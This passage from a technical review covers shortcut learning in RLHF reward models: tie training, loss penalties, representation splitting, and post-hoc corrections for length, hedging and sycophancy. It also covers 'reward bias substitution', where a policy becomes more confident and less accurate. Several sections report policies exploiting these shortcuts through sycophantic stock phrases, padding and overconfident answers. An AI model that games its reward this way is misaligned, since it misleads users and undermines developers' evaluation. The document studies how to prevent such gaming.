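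Developers could instead add comparisons in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. These counterexamples reduce the feature's weight faster than ties do, but they can push it below zero. If pairs like the misranked one made up 40% of the example's training data, both versions of the loss would give the feature a negative weight. A reward model could go from favouring long answers to penalising them this way, much as the newer models in Fein and colleagues' maths tests did. Counterexamples also require someone to name and measure the spurious feature, whereas ties can reduce reliance on features nobody has thought of, provided that the responses happen to differ in them.

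### Tests of tie training

The neural network had stayed at 25% accuracy under reversed correlations however many comparisons it saw, but it reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of its training data. The benefit was small with few comparisons and grew as more were added. Moya and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the network was when the spurious features favoured the better response than when they favoured the worse one. Ties reduced this gap from about 70 percentage points to 45, which is still large enough to show that the network relied heavily on the spurious features.

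Each tie in this experiment paired a response with a copy in which every spurious feature had the opposite sign, and the test reversed the same features. Real ties would rarely match the later change in correlations so closely.

In a second experiment, Moya and colleagues generated descriptions of hotels and used DPO to train a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and some amenities. Seven other attributes, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but were correlated with it in the training data. The test sets kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it.

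The experiment used two kinds of tie, both between hotels of nearly equal quality. The informative ties gave one hotel the best values of all seven spurious attributes and the other the worst. The non-informative ties set those attributes according to quality, so the two hotels looked much alike.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
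| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data than the first model, but the two kinds of tie added the same amount. The 10-point difference between the two kinds under the reversed correlation must therefore come from what the ties contained.

The model trained with informative ties did worst when there was no correlation, which doesn't fit the simple account. A model that ignored the seven attributes would score about the same on all three tests, and one that still relied on them slightly would do worst when the correlation was reversed. Perhaps the model learned to discount the attributes when they were all excellent or all poor, as in the ties and the reversed test, but was still influenced by other combinations.

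The model is small, the hotels are synthetic, and the researchers knew exactly which attributes were spurious. No one has yet run a comparable test on natural preference data to see whether tie training reduces flattery or excessive length.

### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie is nearly useless for training if the model already gives the two equally good responses the same score, because the margin and the gradient are then both zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya and colleagues, October 2026) works out which ties from a large pool would most reduce the model's reliance on spurious features.

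They measure reliance by the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score difference in ordinary comparisons:

E = average of (θ_s · Δφ_s)².

Squaring counts a preference for a feature and a penalty on it alike. The influence of tie j is the rate at which E falls when that tie enters the training data with a small weight:

A_j = (β/2N) · tanh(m_j/2) · (∇E · K⁻¹ d_j).

N is the number of ordinary comparisons, and ∇E is the gradient of E with respect to the spurious weights. The matrix K describes how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist a change in those weights after the core weights have adjusted. The tanh term gives the strength of the tie's push, and the last term gives how far that push lowers E. A negative influence means the tie would increase reliance. To a first approximation, the influences of different ties add up, so the best k ties are those with the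 largest influence.

Computing K and ∇E is expensive in a language model, and ∇E requires knowing the spurious features. The margin m_j is much easier to get, because it needs only the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to the two responses. Moya and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected influence of a tie with margin m is proportional to

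m · tanh(m/2).

A tie should help more the larger its margin is, whether positive or negative, so developers can keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

The proof assumes a log-linear policy trained to the minimum of its loss. It also assumes that the ties are exact, that their spurious differences are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary comparisons, and that their total weight is small. In real training the total weight is not small, and two similar ties partly duplicate each other because training on one shrinks the margin of the other. The ranking does not account for this overlap.

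In a linear model that met most of these conditions, the predicted influence of single ties had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign 99.8% of the time. When the correlations were reversed, training on the 100 ties with the largest margins gave about the same accuracy as training on 300 random ones. A small neural reward model did better with 500 selected ties than with 1,500 random ones.

For language models, Moya and colleagues used a new version of the hotel task and a task with emojis. For the emoji task, they took pairs of a safe and an unsafe response from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and inserted small blue diamonds, usually more in the safe response. Each tie consisted of a safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training with different selections from a pool of 2,000 ties.

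| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen3-4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on the hotels and Qwen 12.7%. The Qwen results come from a single run. In both Llama tasks, selecting by margin did at least about as well as selecting by estimated influence, and took much less computation.

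High accuracy under a reversed correlation could also mean that the model had learned the opposite shortcut. Moya and colleagues checked this with test pairs in which the spurious attributes had no relation to quality. On the hotel data, the selected ties had mostly removed the shortcut. Llama's accuracy on these pairs was 73.4% without ties, 85.7% with 500 random ties, and 92.9% with 500 selected ties.

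The 30.5% is much lower than the 64% in the first hotel experiment, but the two tasks differ. In the new version, part of a hotel's quality was a random amount that did not appear in its description, while the seven spurious attributes usually tracked its total quality. These attributes therefore carried information about quality that the core features lacked, like the shortcut in the neural-network experiment.

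Removing a feature that carries such information can reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs. Accuracy did not fall on the hotels, but on the emojis, Llama's accuracy under the original correlation fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all the ties, and the linear model's fell from 86.0% to 84.2%.

### Adding ties to a model that already has the shortcut

The models above trained on comparisons and ties together from the start. Developers who find a shortcut in a finished model might prefer to keep training it with ties added. Moya and colleagues compared the two approaches on the hotel task.

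With 100 selected ties, continued training reached 67.3% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 55.9% for fresh training. With all 2,000 ties, continued training did much worse than fresh training, reaching 80.2% compared with 95.3%.

Continued training also failed in a way that the accuracy scores did not show. The researchers took pairs of hotels that differed only in spurious attributes and measured the average squared margin between them. Before training on any ties, it was 27.4, or a typical margin of about 5.2, which means odds of almost 200 to 1 in favor of one of two equally good hotels. Fresh training with all the ties reduced the squared margin to 0.48. Continued training increased it to 32.8, even though accuracy improved on both the reversed and the uncorrelated test pairs. The emoji task showed the same pattern.

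It is unclear why the order matters so much. Moya and colleagues suggest that many ties change the loss enough to make the old model a poor starting point, but they have not tested this. Under the linear theory, the order should make no difference after enough training, and it made none in their linear model.

### When a tie is not really a tie

Moya and colleagues could guarantee that responses were equally good because they wrote the rule that defined quality. With real responses, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and that judge may share the bias that the ties are meant to remove.

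Random mistakes in identifying ties do little harm. If the "ties" in the numerical example actually differ in quality by half a unit, in a direction unrelated to the spurious feature, then with 25% ties the core weight falls from 0.338 to 0.329 and the spurious weight rises from 0.195 to 0.205. Moya and colleagues confirmed in a linear model that near-ties still work as long as their spurious differences are much larger than their core differences.

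A systematic mistake is worse because the model ends up with the judge's bias. Suppose the spurious feature is length, and the judge values one unit of length as much as half a unit of quality. The judge will call two responses equal when one is half a unit better and the other is one unit longer. Balanced labels push the margin on these pairs to zero, which happens when the weight on length is half the weight on quality. With 25% of these ties, the weights are 0.322 for quality and 0.254 for length. Adding more ties brings the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight closer to one half but never below it. If the judge valued one unit of length as much as two units of quality, the ties would make the model worse than it would be without them, with weights of 0.254 for quality and 0.423 for length.

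Choosing ties by their margins may increase this risk. A large margin between two supposedly equal responses can come from a shortcut or from a real difference in quality that the judge missed. In the second case, training on the pair as a tie would weaken the model's weight on a core feature. This problem did not arise in Moya and colleagues' experiments, where the two responses in every tie had the same core content by construction, but it could arise in a pool of human judgements.

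Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs from real tasks to ordinary DPO training made translation and summarisation worse. Variants of DPO that give ties a probability of their own avoided this decline. These experiments weren't designed to remove a shortcut, so they don't contradict the results on hotels. They do suggest that training with ordinary DPO on every pair that annotators marked as equal can have side effects.

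Some interfaces already let annotators declare a tie, so developers can collect tied pairs with little extra effort. Developers can also have a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then have people check the result. Both kinds of ties reduce the reward model's reliance only on features that differ between the two responses. If annotators declare ties mainly between answers that sound equally confident, the model's weight on confidence will hardly change.

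The theory predicts that tie training works simply because it weakens the spurious correlation in the dataset. The method is only useful if the new data are easier to get than a dataset without the correlation. Balanced labels help because they break the link between the spurious features and the winner without anyone having to measure those features. Someone still has to find pairs of equal quality, and Moya and colleagues list doing so automatically as an open problem.

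Ties also can't fully correct comparisons that reward the wrong thing. If annotators prefer confident answers even when the answers are false, their ordinary comparisons keep raising the weight on confidence. Accurate ties would lower the final weight, but the same annotators are unlikely to supply them because they would usually choose the more confident of two equally good answers. Developers could ask experts to spend more time on a small set of ties, which could reduce reliance on features that mislead hurried annotators. This would not help when a false answer persuades the experts too.

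## Can a different training objective, or a correction to the finished model, remove shortcuts?

Developers who can't get better comparisons can change how a reward model learns from the ones they have, or correct its scores after training. Some methods add a penalty to the loss, others divide the model's internal representation, and others edit the finished model. Most require developers to name the shortcut first, and all can remove useful information along with it.

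### Penalising rewards that vary with a named feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a reward model to be counterfactually invariant, meaning that a response's reward stays the same when only its spurious feature changes. Enforcing this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, which they consider hard to make. They instead enforce a condition that every invariant model meets under their causal assumptions: rewards must be statistically independent of the feature. If the feature is length, for example, short and long responses should have the same distribution of rewards.

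For length, they sort the responses into bins and add a penalty to the usual loss:

average of −log σ(margin) + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′).

The penalty sums the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) over all pairs of bins. MMD measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. An unconditional version compares all responses, while a conditional version compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, so winners can still be both longer and better on average.

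Wang and colleagues tested both versions on reward models based on Llama-3 8B. For sycophancy, they used questions in which an unsure user suggests the right answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the winning response with 80% probability and to the losing one with 20% probability. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 63%, and the conditional one to 20%. The phrase was true for every prompt, so the experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a fixed phrase, but it didn't test whether the policy would contradict a user who was wrong.

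Another test used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular topic, such as food or music. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the average bias from 18 points to 6, but accuracy fell from 74% to 59% in a task with only two possible answers. A low bias score can therefore come from a model that has learned less overall, including less of what it was meant to learn. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 12 points but raised accuracy to 88%. On Yelp reviews, both penalties greatly improved accuracy.

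### A perfect score can fail the independence test

Making reward independent of length can conflict with rewarding quality, even when the reward model has no shortcut. Suppose two responses differ in quality by A + I, where A is the difference in accuracy and I is the difference in useful information. They differ in length by I + P, where P is the difference in padding. Suppose also that A, I and P are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

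A reward model with margin A + I ranks every pair correctly and ignores padding. Its margin still has a correlation of 0.5 with length, because information takes words. Subtracting the part of the margin that length predicts gives

A + I − ½(I + P) = A + ½I − ½P.

This margin is independent of length, but it gives information only half the credit and penalises padding. It ranks 83% of pairs correctly. In their derivation, Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that anything length does not affect is also independent of length.

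The same problem arises in PRISM, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, designed to handle several shortcuts at once. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ corr(reward, feature j)²,

where the correlations come from the whole training batch, and

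K = Σ α_j · exp(−(winner's feature j − loser's feature j)² / ω_j²).

The weights α_j sum to 1, and ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls off. K is close to 1 when the two responses are alike on the listed features. Subtracting it makes the pair look harder, so the model learns more from comparisons that those features can't explain. In the experiments λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, so subtracting K strengthened a pair's gradient by at most about a tenth, and the correlation penalty probably matters more.

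In theory, K averages similarity over all the edits in a mathematical group, such as lengthening a response or changing its tone. Text edits only loosely form a group, because every edit in a group must be exactly reversible, and shortening an answer usually loses content. The version used in practice compares measured features instead.

Ye and colleagues used PRISM to train a Llama-3 8B reward model on a mixture of eight public datasets. It averaged 87.8% on RewardBench. The project that assembled the mixture had trained an ordinary reward model with the same base, which averaged 84.7%, and a competing method with that base reached 87.0%. Comparisons on other benchmarks are harder to interpret because the rival models had different training data. PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, as expected, since it was trained against such correlations. Oddly,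 the list of shortcut features also included GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity. If those ratings are accurate, the penalty on helpfulness works against a core feature.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, leave the rewards alone and reduce the influence of comparisons that the model seems to be fitting with a shortcut. Before training, fixed rules rewrite each winning response to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the rewritten versions. Let Δ be the average absolute change in the margin and F the share of rewritten winners that now score below the loser. With the settings in the paper, the pair's weight in the loss is

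w = max(0.1, 1 − Δ − μF),

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. If the winner leads by 0.8 with bold text and by 0.5 without it, the weight is 0.7. If it would trail by 0.2 without the bold text, the weight is 0.1. The formula depends on the scale of the rewards, so late in training a winner whose lead shrinks from 6 to 5 also gets the minimum weight.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the HelpSteer3 dataset. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where the answer that is more polished in style is right in the Easy pairs and wrong in the Hard pairs. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B.

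| Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Weights fixed before training | 88.7% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Weights set once, after a warm-up | 90.0% | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Weights updated throughout | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Weights computed before training hurt performance because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts they were meant to detect. Updating the weights during training helped considerably. The larger model's accuracy on the Hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, although guessing would give 50%, and its overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed (67.9% to 68.0%).

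Developers must write rules that remove the shortcut without changing the content, but they don't have to decide in advance which pairs are suspicious. The rules apply only to the winning response in each pair. A preference keeps its full weight if it depends on something the rules don't change, such as a flattering claim.

### Separating quality from everything else

A reward model could also store spurious information in a part that doesn't affect the score. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. According to Wang and colleagues, developers then use only the quality head in reinforcement learning. This approach works only for a feature that developers have identified and can measure.

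Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without naming any feature. Their model, CausalRM, converts the final activations h into two sets of numbers, z_c (128 numbers) and z_n (512 numbers). The score depends only on z_c. The training loss is

L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₃ KL_n − λ₄ L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
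- KL_c is a bottleneck that limits how much information z_c carries about h, and KL_n does the same for z_n.
- ĥ is a reconstruction of h from z_c and z_n together, so the model can't simply throw information away.
- L_adv is the loss of an extra head that tries to predict the winner from z_n. The head learns to lower this loss, while the rest of the model learns to raise it. As a result, z_n should end up useless for predicting preferences.

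Yang and colleagues call z_c causal, but the loss separates information by whether it predicts the labels, and length often does. The adversarial term pushes length out of z_n, and the reconstruction term encourages keeping it in z_c, where it can affect the score. Only the bottleneck on z_c counters this, by favouring the removal of information that is redundant for predicting the labels. When length and accuracy overlap, it could just as well remove information about accuracy.

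The results are better than this argument would lead one to expect. Yang and colleagues trained models based on Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF after adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winners and 20% of losers. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response won 94% of the time. They also added the phrase to a random 30% of test responses. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% without the planted phrase to 59.2%, below the roughly 62% expected if it chose the response with the phrase whenever only one had it. CausalRM's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

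InfoRM, an earlier method that has a bottleneck but doesn't divide the representation, fell from 70.8% to 66.8%. Much of the protection may therefore come from the bottleneck, though the two methods used different settings. It remains unclear why a model trained to predict the labels would not use such a good predictor.

In mathematics, with models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, policies trained against CausalRM correctly answered 74.0% of problems of familiar types, compared with 67.8% for policies trained against an ordinary reward model. InfoRM's policy reached 48.0%, apparently because it often failed to give the final answer in the required format.

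### Subtracting the effect of length

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit the correction to the model's own scores instead. As Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the method, it assumes that each reward is the sum of an unbiased reward and a term that depends only on length. It estimates that term, b, by regression on responses of similar length and subtracts it:

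corrected reward = reward − b(length).

Suppose that 100-word responses average 1 point and 300-word responses average 3. After subtracting the average for its length, a 300-word response that scored 3.5 has 0.5 points left and a 100-word response that scored 2 has 1, so the shorter one now ranks higher. This correction needs only a set of scored responses, without labels. But the regression can't separate the effect of length on the score from the effect of content. In the example with information and padding, calibration would turn the perfect reward model into the one that penalises padding and ranks 83% of pairs correctly.

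### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the model. To find a direction for length, they take the activations at the last token for long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. The direction p is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every response before the reward head computes the score:

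h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p, which is called null-space projection. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the projection lowers the reward by (p · h)(w · p). Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 3 for a long solution and 1 for a short one. The long solution loses 1.5 points and the short one loses 0.5, which removes a 1-point advantage for the long solution.

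The projection also affects any other feature whose direction overlaps with p. If moving one unit along the accuracy direction raises the reward by 1 point, and that direction has an overlap of 0.6 with p, the projection reduces the gain to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 points.

The table shows how often the five reward models scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Long correct solution, before | Long correct solution, after | Short correct solution, after |
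|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

The gap between long and short solutions shrank for every model, and accuracy on short solutions hardly changed for the four newer models. DeBERTa lost the apparent skill that came from preferring longer solutions. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

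A direction found on maths problems may be wrong for other prompts. On RewardBench 2, projection reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The correlation rose because the projection corrected Skywork's penalty on long maths solutions, while the model tended to favour length elsewhere. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

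For hedging, the direction came from pairs of answers that differed only in whether they expressed uncertainty. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and projection reduced that loss to about zero. On questions where the newer models could already identify the correct answer, projection also made them less likely to prefer its plain version to the hedged one, a preference that Fein and colleagues consider right. They chose the plain version 55% to 77% of the time, down from at least 84%.

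Results for position bias were mixed. On multiple-choice maths problems, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.7.

Projection could not cleanly remove agreement with users' wrong suggestions, because the activations seem to represent agreement along much the same direction as useful signals. Fein and colleagues think sensitivity to a language model's style is just as hard to remove, because it is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

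### Fixing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues change single neurons instead of a direction. They measure five features of each response, which are length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activations at the last token correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively. Whenever the reward model scores a response, these neurons get their median activation from a set of 500 examples:

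corrected margin = r(winner, m*) − r(loser, m*),

where m* contains the medians. Both responses now have the same values in those neurons, so the neurons no longer carry any difference in length or formatting. The method changes less than 2% of all neurons, most of them in early layers. It needs a formula for each feature and preference labels for the 500 examples, which also determine how many neurons to change.

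### Overcorrection

Published results for these methods mostly come from different reward models, data and tests, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly. However, Shinoda and colleagues tested three corrections on the same two models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where a model unaffected by style should score about the same on Easy and Hard pairs.

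| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Length calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons set to median | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Calibration brought GRM's preference for polished answers close to zero. It overcorrected FsfairX, which became much better at recognising right answers when they were plain than when they were polished. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, which hid this change. On RewardBench, the same correction raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so how well the correction appears to work depends on the test.

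Shinoda and colleagues say that their neuron method avoids this trade-off. The table suggests that it does so largely because it corrects very little. The gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank by only 2 points for GRM and grew slightly for FsfairX. The method may still help policies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on FsfairX's choices, had a win rate of 49.7% on AlpacaEval 2 without a correction, 51.2% with the neuron method and 47.1% with calibration. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 37.8%, 39.5% and 43.1% respectively, which moved calibration from last to first.

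Overcorrection is hard to avoid when a feature is partially informative, because the best weight for it is usually neither zero nor the one the model learned. In the earlier example, quality is A + I and length is I + P. If the reward model can judge accuracy and length but can't recognise useful information, its margin is A plus some weight times the difference in length.

| Weight on length | Pairs ranked correctly |
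|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| ½ | 83% |
| 0 | 75% |
| −½ | 59% |

A model that gives length twice the ideal weight still ranks more pairs correctly than one that ignores length, because length is its only evidence about information. Removing that evidence makes sense if a policy is going to exploit it. If the differences in padding became five times as large, the model with a weight of ½ would rank only 63% of pairs correctly, while the one that ignores length would stay at 75%. The right weight depends on which responses the reward model will score.

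Fein and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the strength α of a projection. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked which version each reward model scored highest. The table shows the correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and whether the model could identify the correct answer, so higher is better.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
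|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full projection more than doubled the correlation for the first model but removed most of it for the other two, whose preference for stated confidence already depended on whether they could identify the answer. Developers would have to choose α separately for each reward model and would need questions with known answers to notice when the correction starts to remove useful information.

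## Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another, at least in one experiment. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty on length. It wrote shorter answers, but it also claimed more confidence and got fewer factual questions right. They call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting for one spurious feature leads the policy to exploit another. Nobody knows how common this is, and a simpler possible explanation for their result is that the penalty removed something useful.

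Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) says the field lacked a theory of when this happens. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, so a model can pass them while relying on an unknown one.

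### When does another feature grow?

Removing the reward for length doesn't necessarily make a policy exploit confidence more. Suppose length, confidence and quality vary independently among the reference policy's responses, each with variance 1, and the reward is their sum. With a fixed β, the optimal policy raises the average of each feature by 1/β. If developers subtract length from the reward, confidence still rises by 1/β.

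Best-of-n selection works differently because it picks one response from a fixed number. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With all three features in the reward, the selected response averages 0.58m above the mean on each. Without length, it averages 0.71m above the mean on both confidence and quality, a 22% increase. Removing one shortcut therefore strengthens the other, but it also strengthens selection for quality. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if developers stop it at a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy.

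Correlations between features matter even when β is fixed. If the reward gives a points per unit of length, and length and confidence have a correlation of ρ in the reference policy's responses, removing the reward for length changes average confidence by

−ρa/β.

So confidence rises only if longer responses tend to be less confident. This is plausible because language models often give longer, more hedged answers when they are uncertain, and a shorter answer leaves less room for hedges.

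It is harder to predict whether penalising length would increase or reduce sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts for which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. But they also cite Beigi and colleagues, who found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. In that setting, removing the reward for length should reduce sycophancy.

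### What a correction changes

Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model depends on each feature with a regression. Let φ be the list of features and r the reward. The linear reliance is

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r],

where the averages are over the audit distribution. The entries of g are the coefficients of the linear combination of features that best predicts the reward. A single-feature correction for feature i subtracts that feature's part:

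corrected reward = r − g_i φ_i.

On the audit distribution, this sets the coefficient of feature i to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Feature i is therefore guaranteed to pass an audit on the same data, regardless of how a policy later behaves under the new reward.

The coefficient can also depend on which responses the audit contains. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that depended on both a spurious feature and its square. With the same reward model and reference policy, the feature's coefficient was −1.40 on audit data where the feature averaged −1.5, and 1.00 where it averaged zero. The correction based on the first audit raised the optimised policy's true quality by 0.14, while the one based on the second lowered it by 0.10.

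To classify what a correction does, they compare the policy optimised for the original reward with the one optimised for the corrected reward.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

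The right-hand column covers changes in either direction. If a length correction also made a policy less sycophantic and more accurate, it would count as a success with a side effect, even though developers would welcome both changes. The classification also shows only that quality and another feature changed, not that one caused the other.

### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can reliably tell these outcomes apart. This holds for ranking accuracy, correlations with length and any combination of such measures, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response.

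In the proof's example, the reward is length + confidence + quality, and the three features are independent in the audit data. The correction subtracts length. Four reference policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their responses. By the formula above, removing length changes each of these two features by −(its correlation with length)/β. The table uses β = 1.

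| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same reward model, correction and audit data, so they also have the same audit scores. Confidence falls in the substitution case, although the word "substitution" suggests it would rise. Changing that correlation to −0.5 would make confidence rise without affecting the proof.

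The theorem shows that audit scores can fail to separate the outcomes, but the scores may still be useful most of the time. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO.

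The proof also requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If auditors use the reference policy's responses and know β, they can weight each response by exp(r/β), normalise the weights for each prompt, and estimate the optimised policy's behaviour. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is also when a shortcut can do the most damage.

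A second theorem shows that an evaluator can always identify the outcome from the averages of true quality and every spurious feature under both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use exactly these averages. The hard part is measuring true quality and listing every spurious feature. Policy evaluations such as AlpacaEval estimate quality but don't report changes in confidence or sycophancy.

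Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, on at least two reference policies from different model families. They ask developers to report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They also ask how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards, since rescaling changes the optimal policy without changing any ranking.

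### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

For the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised hedged correct answers in earlier tests, supplied the scores. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies with different random seeds for each value.

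They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. The last row of the table gives the probability that the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
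|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty barely changed TriviaQA accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the later changes. At λ = 8, accuracy fell and confidence rose. Both changes were statistically significant, but the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52%. The policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

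Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points. Falling accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase.

The stronger penalty also did much more than cancel a preference for length. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. With λ = 4, responses were slightly shorter than before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to establish with four seeds. Harm was clear at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than before training.

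Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's reliance on length. Subtracting a penalty reduces a coefficient's absolute value only if the penalty is less than twice the coefficient. If Skywork-Llama-8B gave fewer than 4 points per 100 tokens, then λ = 8 replaced a preference for long answers with a stronger preference for short ones, which would not count as a correction under the paper's definition.

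### Substitution or a direct cost?

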